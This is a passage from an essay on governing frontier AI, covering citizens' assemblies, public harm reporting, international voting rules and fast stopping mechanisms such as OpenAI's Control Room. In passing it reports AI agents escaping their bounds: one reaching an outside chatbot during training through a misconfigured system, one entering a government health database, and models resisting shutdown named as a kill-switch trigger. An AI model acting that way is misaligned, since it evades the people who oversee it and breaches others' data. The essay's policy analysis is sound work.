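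Small panels can also misrepresent the public by chance. If the public is split 55 to 45 and the organisers draw 100 people purely at random, the minority view will have a majority on the panel about 13 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, that would happen less than once in a thousand draws. A panel needn't start with the same opinions as the public, because members may change their minds once they have heard the evidence. But if a law made the bare majority of one small assembly binding, the decision would sometimes depend on chance. A higher threshold or a second assembly would reduce that risk.

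### California, Taiwan and Belgium

In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's online programme for public deliberation, to every resident who wanted to discuss AI. People answered questions about AI and their work until 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026), and some of them then joined small-group discussions. This second group was meant to reflect the state's workforce, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). More than 2,700 people took part, by Engaged California's count, or about one resident in 14,000.

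Because those 2,700 people opted in, their comments don't show what Californians in general think, but officials can learn from them what worries people and why, which is often more useful than a percentage. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* describes how the state uses AI to turn the contributions into policy recommendations. This lets officials use thousands of comments they might otherwise skim, but participants would need to compare the AI's summary with the comments to know whether it is fair.

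The resulting report came out on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the most support: holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release.

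The recommendations have had no clear effect on policy so far. They will "help guide" decisions, but that wording commits nobody to following them. Newsom presented them as an addition to laws including SB 53 and SB 813, but he had signed both before the report appeared. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide what to do with the report.

Engaged California's first pilot, in 2025, asked survivors of the Los Angeles fires about recovery and produced 19 recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which helps to develop the programme and so is not a neutral judge, described it as turning residents' input directly into coordinated action by their governments. It is also easier for a governor to agree with people who have lost their homes than with people who want to restrict the state's richest industry.

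Participants don't choose the topics. AB 2103, a bill to write the programme into state law, would give that choice to the leaders of the two legislative chambers and a member of the governor's cabinet, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would bar outside funders from choosing topics or taking part in deliberations, and would require the state to report annually on each one. These protections are worthwhile, but a governor and legislature that didn't want public input on licensing frontier models could choose other topics.

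A citizens' assembly in Taiwan has a better claim to have changed the law. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten to discuss how to deal with false information, including fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. They strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers' identities. That July the legislature passed a law that requires this and can make platforms liable for victims' losses if they fail to remove fraudulent advertisements. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have shaped the law more than it caused it. It also helped that fraudulent advertisements, unlike powerful chatbots, have few defenders among voters.

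During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, its government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They finished in April, after the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act, so they were too late to influence that vote. Britain's People's Panel on AI had 11 members, who followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and wrote recommendations. A campaign group ran the panel, so no public authority had promised to respond.

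### When the labs asked the public

AI companies have run similar exercises. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. The teams tried video discussions, online voting and AI tools that summarise opinions. OpenAI then set up a small team to build on the results, though it had committed only to running experiments and had not promised to follow the findings.

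The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the rules with the most support. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own rules, and showed less bias in tests of nine social characteristics. This is decent evidence that a company can use public input to train a model without making it worse. But Anthropic gave the public no continuing right to write Claude's rules. Both exercises also dealt with how a model behaves, which is the easiest of the key decisions for a company to reverse.

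### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Many people who dislike these limited consultations want the public to take a larger part in more decisions. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks this is the wrong remedy. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he makes five objections to involving more people, more deeply, in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment.

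He argues first that the call for participation is poorly justified, because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimacy. A government needs to justify its power to the people it coerces, but a company that chooses a chatbot's tone coerces nobody. This is a good objection to public votes on tone, but it has less force against votes on public law, such as Monterey Park's ban, because laws do coerce people. It also has less force for anyone who accepts the all-affected principle, under which the patients in Kenya are owed a say even though the developer never gave them orders.

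Himmelreich's second objection is that participation duplicates existing institutions. Legislatures, courts and regulators can deal with AI, and adding an assembly may just confuse people about who is responsible. This would be persuasive if those institutions were using their powers, but no public body in the EU, California, New York or Britain has a right under AI law to approve the release of a frontier model. Citizens who petitioned for a vote on data centres often did so because their elected boards had approved a project they opposed.

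His third objection, that participation takes up resources and so leads to injustice, is harder to dismiss. If the frontier labs together made 40 key decisions a year and an assembly of 100 people spent 25 hours on each, that would take 100,000 hours. This is about as much as 55 full-time staff work in a year, while the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff. The burden would also fall unevenly. A retired engineer can spare three weekends more easily than a cleaner with two jobs, and people affected by several AI systems might have to attend several panels to protect themselves.

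Himmelreich also calls participation morally myopic, meaning that it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. A panel on whether a hospital should use an AI system might spend three weekends on the system's errors and never ask why the hospital has too few nurses. The data-centre votes are open to a similar criticism, since the residents of one town had little reason to consider people elsewhere who would have used the computing power. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking a broader question and hearing witnesses from outside the town, but they can't give those outsiders a vote.

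Finally, he thinks participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it. A woman who loses her benefits because of a faulty algorithm needs the money back and a rule that stops it from happening again, and a seat on a panel would give her neither. Offering her only the seat would be odd, but somebody has to get the rule passed, and people with no political power have often waited a long time for others to do it.

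Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer sceptics more generally. They identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks, and conclude only that people shouldn't dismiss it too early or for bad reasons. Acosta-Navas and colleagues are closer to Himmelreich than they might seem, because they too object to companies that use the language of democracy without any collective governance behind it.

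Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to the companies. He asks how to democratise AI more than whether to. On that view, money would be better spent on a regulator that answers to elected politicians and publishes the reasons for its decisions than on forty assemblies.

For routine decisions he is probably right. Few people want to spend a weekend on the thresholds in a cybersecurity test, and an agency can hire people who do. His objections are weaker against occasional participation in large decisions, such as how much risk to accept or whether to license releases at all. Those decisions come up every few years, so they would take little of people's time, and they depend more on values than on expertise. An assembly could also check the agency he wants to strengthen, for example by reviewing each year whether the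 agency had stayed within the limits the legislature set.

### Reporting harm after release

Anyone can participate by reporting a harm, which takes a few minutes rather than three weekends. The people who report are those who have noticed a problem, whether or not a lottery would have picked them.

Medicine has relied on such reports for decades. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, so that doctors could report suspected side effects, and patients can now report them too. A single report proves little, because people fall ill for many reasons, but a cluster of similar ones can lead the regulator to change a warning or withdraw a drug. Trials before approval would often miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, and tests of an AI model before release can also miss rare failures.

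The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors check it and group it with related reports. The database helps researchers and journalists find patterns, but its editors can't make a developer respond. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. "Critical" covers only the gravest cases, such as a death or injury caused by someone stealing a model's weights, so a person whose chatbot gave her dangerous medical advice would have to report it elsewhere.

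Victims often can't tell that AI was involved. The 6,000 patients in the earlier example knew at most that someone had stolen their records, and only the developer's logs connected the theft to its model. Reports from the public will therefore reveal more about chatbots that mislead their users than about criminals who use a model against strangers. Companies' rivals, or people with a grudge, may also send in false reports, so somebody has to check every report.

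A report has more force when an agency has to respond. Under American law, anyone can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate a possible defect in a car. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial. If an investigation confirms a safety defect, the agency can order a recall. Under a similar rule for AI, a clinic whose patients' records were lost could petition a regulator to review the model involved, and the regulator would have to explain a refusal. But the clinic would have no power to stop the model, and a lab could release a successor within 120 days.

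## Sharing decisions between countries

A petition like that works only if the regulator has power over the developer. If the clinic were in Kenya and the developer in California, Kenyan officials could review the model but could hardly make the developer answer. Richer countries have the same difficulty. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, yet Australians don't elect anyone who decides how OpenAI tests its models.

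On the same day, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council can impose duties on every UN member, which no other international body discussed here can do. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could not make the US government restrain an American lab without that government's consent.

### Advice, standards and binding decisions

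Governments are free to ignore an international body's advice. A standard describes how to do something, such as test a model, and developers have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to. A binding decision creates a legal duty, usually for states, which must then pass or enforce laws that bind companies.

| Body | What it produces | Who decides | What governments must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
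| UN scientific panel | Advice | 40 experts | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion and a summary | Two co-chairs write the summary | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | The institutes that take part | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding duties | Each state, by ratifying | Bring their laws into line |
| UN Security Council | Statements and binding decisions | 15 members, five of them with vetoes | Carry out the binding decisions |

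The UN panel's members serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military AI from the panel's work.

The UN scientific panel's first report warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments want assessments that take politics into account, but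 scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That is a strong statement from 40 experts from every region, but the panel cannot make OpenAI change anything.

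According to the United Nations, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach". The United States' vote counted the same as Paraguay's, but losing had little effect on it because the panel can only advise.

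The work of the network of AI safety institutes is closer to setting standards. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Kenya, founded the network with the European Union in 2024, and some members have tested models together to compare their testing methods. This helps small institutes, which can use the work of larger ones. China was not among the founders, and no government has to adopt the methods.

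The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether any uses need a moratorium or ban. But each country may choose how to deal with private companies, and the treaty exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. A conference of the member states follows up on compliance but can't fine anyone. The United States signed in 2024 but isn't bound until it ratifies, so the treaty adds little to what state law requires for a model released from California.

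### The Geneva dialogue and the Citizens' Track

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. The first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 outside organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and wrote the summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The resolution didn't require governments to vote on these areas, and few would have voted against any of them.

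The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means developing the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that a vote of governments and a vote of people could set different priorities, although self-selected submissions can't prove that governments misjudge their citizens.

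A campaign called the Citizens' Track wants members of the public to have a regular place in these talks. It follows a similar track on climate that began at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks the Dialogue to identify questions that need wider debate and to invite communities around the world to hold assemblies on them. The assemblies would report back to the 2027 Dialogue. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, also proposes "docking points", where international forums would commit to hearing and considering the assemblies' conclusions. This would be a stronger right to be consulted than an open call for submissions provides.

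So far the campaign has organised more outside the Dialogue than within it. Its supporters launched it at a university in Geneva on the Dialogue's second day (Connected by Data, 2026). The resolution gives citizens' assemblies no formal role, and none of the co-chairs' four areas of agreement concerns them. On 31 July the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run an assembly.

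The next opportunity is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the new co-chairs, who come from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 47,000 people. They choose the main topics and could invite assemblies to report. They will also lead talks between governments on priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

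*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a citizens' assembly represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments. If the assembly had 100 seats and mirrored the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. A purely random draw would leave Kenya without a member about half the time. Independence would protect members from pressure, although those from authoritarian countries might still be afraid to speak freely at home. It would also mean that no government was bound to carry out the assembly's decisions.

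### A convention in 2027

Unlike a dialogue, a treaty could create duties. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 18 November, after listing the gaps in domestic law, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

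The committee chose that year because Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The presidency will give Britain influence over the agenda, but the G20 works by consensus and can't make law. The inquiry is in its first stage, and the committee can only make recommendations to the government.

If governments agreed on a convention, legislatures would have a say in ratifying it. The House of Commons can block a treaty, and the US Senate must approve one by a two-thirds majority. But diplomats would already have settled the text, and changing it would mean renegotiating with every other country. Voters who wanted stricter limits on training would have to influence their government before the negotiations ended.

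### Who authorised the people deciding

Many people would judge a convention by whether it prevented disasters. Erman and Furendal think this is not enough, because it treats governance as carrying out an agenda that somebody has already set. A treaty could work well and still pursue goals that a few labs and ministries chose. Their objection that nobody authorised the companies is part of a longer argument about what would make global governance democratic:

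1. Governance is democratic to the extent that it meets the all-affected principle, with everyone's say, direct or indirect, on equal terms.
2. Anyone who decides on other people's behalf therefore needs their authorisation. Voters can give it directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or an elected body can delegate it, as when national governments appoint the European Commission.
3. Tech companies owe their influence to knowledge and economic power instead, so they can be "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as openness, but not "democratic agents".
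4. Campaign groups and other nonprofits could become democratic agents if states delegated a task to them. The Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law.

The argument applies well to the AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of countries such as Rwanda and Estonia alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. By this argument, the executives speak only for themselves, even if their advice is sensible. The Citizens' Track is in a better position because a treaty could give assemblies a defined task, but until one does, its supporters have no mandate either.

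Delegation is only as democratic as the body that delegates, which weakens the argument. The General Assembly authorised the scientific panel, but many of the governments that voted for it had never won a free election. Erman and Furendal seem aware of this, since they refer to collaboration between "(democratic) states". Authorisation also doesn't settle how much weight each country should have, and countries would argue about that first if a body had the power to stop a model.

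### Three ways to count votes

Suppose five countries create a joint authority that votes on whether developers may release frontier models. China and the United States host the leading developers. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Kenya and Estonia mostly use models that other countries build.

With one vote per state, each of the five countries has 20 percent of the votes. Kenya, the Netherlands and Estonia, with 76 million people between them, could outvote China and the United States, with 1.75 billion. An Estonian would in effect count for as much as 1,000 Chinese. Allocating votes by population would remove that imbalance, but China would then have 77 percent of the votes and could decide everything alone.

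Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed something in between in 1946, when the UN was new. He wanted every citizen of every member country to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. The reasoning takes five steps:

1. Imagine a country that votes yes or no by simple majority. Pick one citizen, and call the number of other voters 2*m*.
2. Her vote decides the result only if the others split evenly, *m* against *m*.
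3. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split is the number of ways to choose *m* people out of 2*m*, divided by 2²ᵐ. With four other voters, that is 6 in 16, or 37.5 percent.
4. For large numbers this is very close to 1/√(π*m*). In a country with *N* voters it comes to about 0.8/√*N*. With 100 other voters the chance is 8 percent, and with 400 it is 4 percent, so four times as many voters halve it.
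5. Her chance of deciding the authority's vote is her chance of deciding her country's vote, multiplied by her country's chance of deciding the authority's. The first falls with the square root of *N*, so the second must rise with the square root of *N* if citizens everywhere are to be equal.

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would get twice as many votes. The table uses rounded populations and treats every resident as a voter.

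| Country | Population | Square root | One state, one vote | By population | Square-root rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1,400 million | 37,417 | 20% | 76.7% | 54.1% |
| United States | 350 million | 18,708 | 20% | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| Kenya | 57 million | 7,550 | 20% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Netherlands | 18 million | 4,243 | 20% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | 1,183 | 20% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

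The split in the last column would leave some countries with no influence, even though it looks like a fair compromise. With 54 percent of the votes, China could decide every simple-majority vote alone. If decisions needed 75 percent, China and the United States could each block any decision and together pass any, so the other three countries would still have no influence. At 85 percent, the two would also need either Kenya or the Netherlands, but Estonia's votes would never make a difference.

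Penrose's argument is about a country's chance of casting the deciding vote, and its share of the votes is only a rough guide to that chance. The share becomes a better guide as membership grows. If all 193 UN members belonged, China would have between 4 and 5 percent of the votes under the square-root rule, and no country could decide alone.

The assumption that people vote independently is harder to defend, because a frightening incident or a popular leader can move millions of voters in the same direction. If support for a release is instead equally likely to be any percentage, the chance of an exact tie among 2*m* voters is 1/(2*m* + 1), which is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate rather than to its square root. Equal influence would then require giving countries votes in proportion to their populations. In 2004 the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues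 tested the independence assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. So the square-root rule is probably better defended as a compromise between big and small countries than as a mathematical requirement of equality.

The square-root compromise has had little political success. Poland campaigned for it in the EU in 2007 under the slogan "the square root or death", but the EU chose a double majority. Most EU laws now need the support of 55 percent of member states containing 65 percent of the population. In the five-country authority, a decision under this rule would need the support of three countries, including China, because the other four together have less than a quarter of the population.

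### When a member holds no free elections

All these calculations assume that a country's delegate votes as most of its citizens want. China holds no free national elections, so the leadership of the Communist Party would control its votes, and an ordinary citizen would have no chance of deciding them. Penrose's reasoning therefore doesn't support China's 54 percent.

One response is to give votes only to countries with free elections. Under the square-root rule, the United States would then have 59 percent of the votes and could decide alone. Restricting votes this way would also exclude China's 1.4 billion people from decisions that affect them because of a political system they didn't choose. China would be unlikely to let an authority in which it had no vote restrict its developers. Somebody would have to judge whose elections are free, and members would be tempted to judge their rivals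 harshly.

The case for keeping China's votes is different. Chinese people's interests matter as much as anyone's, and their government may be the only body able to defend them abroad. This argument is based on equal consideration of people's interests rather than an equal say, and it requires trusting a government that its people can't remove. A cap on any member's share of the votes would limit the damage if that trust proved misplaced. It would also restrain a large democracy whose voters cared little about foreigners.

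### Designs with shares and vetoes

People who design joint AI projects usually start from what the leading country might accept. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, has proposed an American-led project to build AGI. The United States would hold slightly more than half of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone, but the most important decisions would require a larger majority and therefore the support of partners.

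His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. In 1964 the American member, the company Comsat, had 61 percent of the vote, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent between them. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any single member to 40 percent. The United States gave up its majority within a decade, which is encouraging, but a satellite network did not threaten any country's military position as superintelligence might.

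The International Atomic Energy Agency, OpenAI's preferred precedent, has a board of 35 countries. Some seats are reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but each member has one vote and none has a veto. The board can find a country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. An AI agency like this could publicly find that an American lab had exceeded an agreed limit, but the United States could then veto any penalty in the Security Council.

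Weighted voting can give a country a veto even if the rules don't mention one. At the International Monetary Fund, the biggest decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 percent, can block them alone. If an AI authority weighted votes by computing power instead of money, the imbalance would be far greater. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and all other countries together have 10 percent, according to estimates in the UN panel's report.

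### Whether the United States and China would accept

The US government has rejected the idea in principle. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He told the Security Council in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

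China presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the founders of the organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. But some experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation offered no clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. China's willingness to host an organisation of friendly states is also weak evidence about whether it would accept the decisions of one that could outvote it.

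The United States and China have made some agreements on AI. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails", although the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep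 humans in charge of military AI*).

These agreements may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would benefit everyone. But the other 191 UN members have no say in them, and either government can abandon them at any time.

History suggests why neither would go further. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear energy whose penalties for violations no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto while only the Americans had the bomb. The country that is behind fears that common rules will keep it there, while the one ahead fears losing its lead. Better inspection would help with a related fear, that the other side will cheat. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. But even a government that fully trusts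 the inspectors may not want to be outvoted.

The United States and China might both accept an authority in which each had a veto. Its effect would depend on what happens when the two countries disagree. If developers needed the authority's approval to release a model, China could block every American model and the United States every Chinese one, so neither would be likely to sign. They would be more likely to accept a rule that developers could release a model unless the authority voted to stop it. Each country could then veto action against its own labs, so the authority could restrain a lab only when the lab's own government agreed.

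Other countries can act without waiting for them. The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing could together require it for any model sold in their markets, and leaving all of those markets would cost a developer more than leaving one. They could also agree on voting rules among themselves without offering anyone a veto. If Kenya joined them under the square-root rule, it would have more votes than the Netherlands, but still no power over what a developer trains in California.

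## Deciding in time, with secret and technical information

If those 21 governments set up a joint authority, its delegates would probably need days to agree to stop a training run, while OpenAI can stop one in under a minute. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

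| Event | Dates | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI halts a model's output after deciding to stop it | November 2026 | At most 35 seconds |
| OpenAI stops a job in which a model has reached the internet | 20 September 2026 | About 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days |
| A US government order keeps Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
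| OpenAI goes from releasing GPT-5.6 to introducing Astra | July to September 2026 | About 2 months |
| Ireland's citizens' assembly studies abortion | November 2016 to April 2017 | 5 months |
| The EU AI Act goes from proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

The 35-second stopping time is counted only from when somebody decides to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Most of the delay came from people working out what to do, and rules made in advance can shorten that delay.

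The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. A developer that released a new leading model every two months would release about thirty in the time the Act took. A legislature could not vote on each of them, but it could decide beforehand what should happen when a model does something dangerous.

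### Thresholds set in advance

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They did so four times in March 2020, with no need for debate while prices were falling. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as a model for AI because people wrote the rule when they were calm.

OpenAI has a similar rule for itself. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that if a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of risk, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. Anyone can see that a share index has fallen 7 percent, but finding out what a model can do takes tests. The developer usually runs them, as OpenAI did with Astra. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rule only moves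 the discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger. A legislature that sets a threshold therefore also needs to put someone other than the developer in charge of measuring whether a model has reached it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computing power. It bases the threshold on computing power rather than capability because we often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Notice would give officials time to prepare, but they couldn't tell from computing power alone which of two equally large runs was dangerous.

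Thresholds can bind regulators as well as companies. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but it never used the strongest of them, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. In the United States, by contrast, a 1991 law normally requires regulators to close a bank or take it over within 90 days if its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets. But a threshold can be based on the wrong measure. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until the week it failed in March 2023, because its official capital ratio left out most of the losses on its bonds.

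Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have each lab publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The lab would state in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step. If it kept building while leaving earlier questions unanswered, outsiders could see the backlog, which the paper calls "review debt". A short review may still be adequate, so the two numbers are better used to flag possible problems than to decide whether a model passes.

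### Stopping until somebody approves

Nineteenth-century British railways treated a missing signal as a sign of danger. When a train was stranded, its guard would walk back along the line and clip small explosives to the rail to warn the next driver. Under an 1898 rule book discussed in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a driver who heard the bang and then saw no signal had to assume the line was unsafe. Control Room applies the same principle by stopping models' output if the system itself breaks down.

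A licensing law applies this default to institutions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval before a developer trains a model, releases its weights or offers access to it. The paper draws on American rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

Approval can take years. The company that built two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. It needed a further finding from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it could load fuel into the first reactor, and that finding came in August 2022, after long construction delays. A four-year review is short compared with the decades a reactor runs, but it would last several times longer than an AI model stays useful.

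Nuclear engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves to calculate how a known design might fail, but AI developers have no comparable method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, as an aspiration, because new capabilities make models' behaviour hard to predict. An agency could still refuse permission when the evidence is poor, but it would probably have to do so often or else approve runs on evidence that a nuclear regulator would reject.

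### Acting first and explaining later

Central banks show how an institution can make fast decisions under slow political control. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent, and the bank sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. The US Federal Reserve cut rates twice between scheduled meetings in March 2020 without asking Congress.

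An AI agency could likewise act at once and answer to legislators afterwards. But there is no agreed measure of the danger from AI comparable to monthly inflation figures. The agency also couldn't undo a decision to let a developer publish dangerous model weights, whereas a central bank that cuts rates too far can usually raise them again. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should hand decisions to an independent agency only if they can specify its goal and society's preferences are reasonably settled. Neither is yet true of AI, so an AI agency with a central bank's independence would be choosing its own goal as well as pursuing it.

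### Emergency orders that lapse

The US government has shown that it can act quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from accessing Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

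As Perez recounts, the government pointed to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards but published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do as much. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a fair process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass. The danger may have been real, but the public could not tell what test Anthropic had failed or how long the order was meant to last.

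Many emergency laws set a time limit. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can order a polluter to stop when there is no time to go to court, but the order normally expires after 60 days. British emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs only a simple majority, but later ones need 60 percent.

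America's National Emergencies Act has a much weaker limit. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Congress can end it early only by passing a resolution, which the president may veto. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

The main American proposal for halting AI lacks a time limit altogether. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would work as follows:

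1. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other senior officials, determines that a serious incident has occurred. This could be a model resisting shutdown, or one causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
2. The secretary orders the developer to restrict the model or shut it down. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to $20 million a day.
3. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
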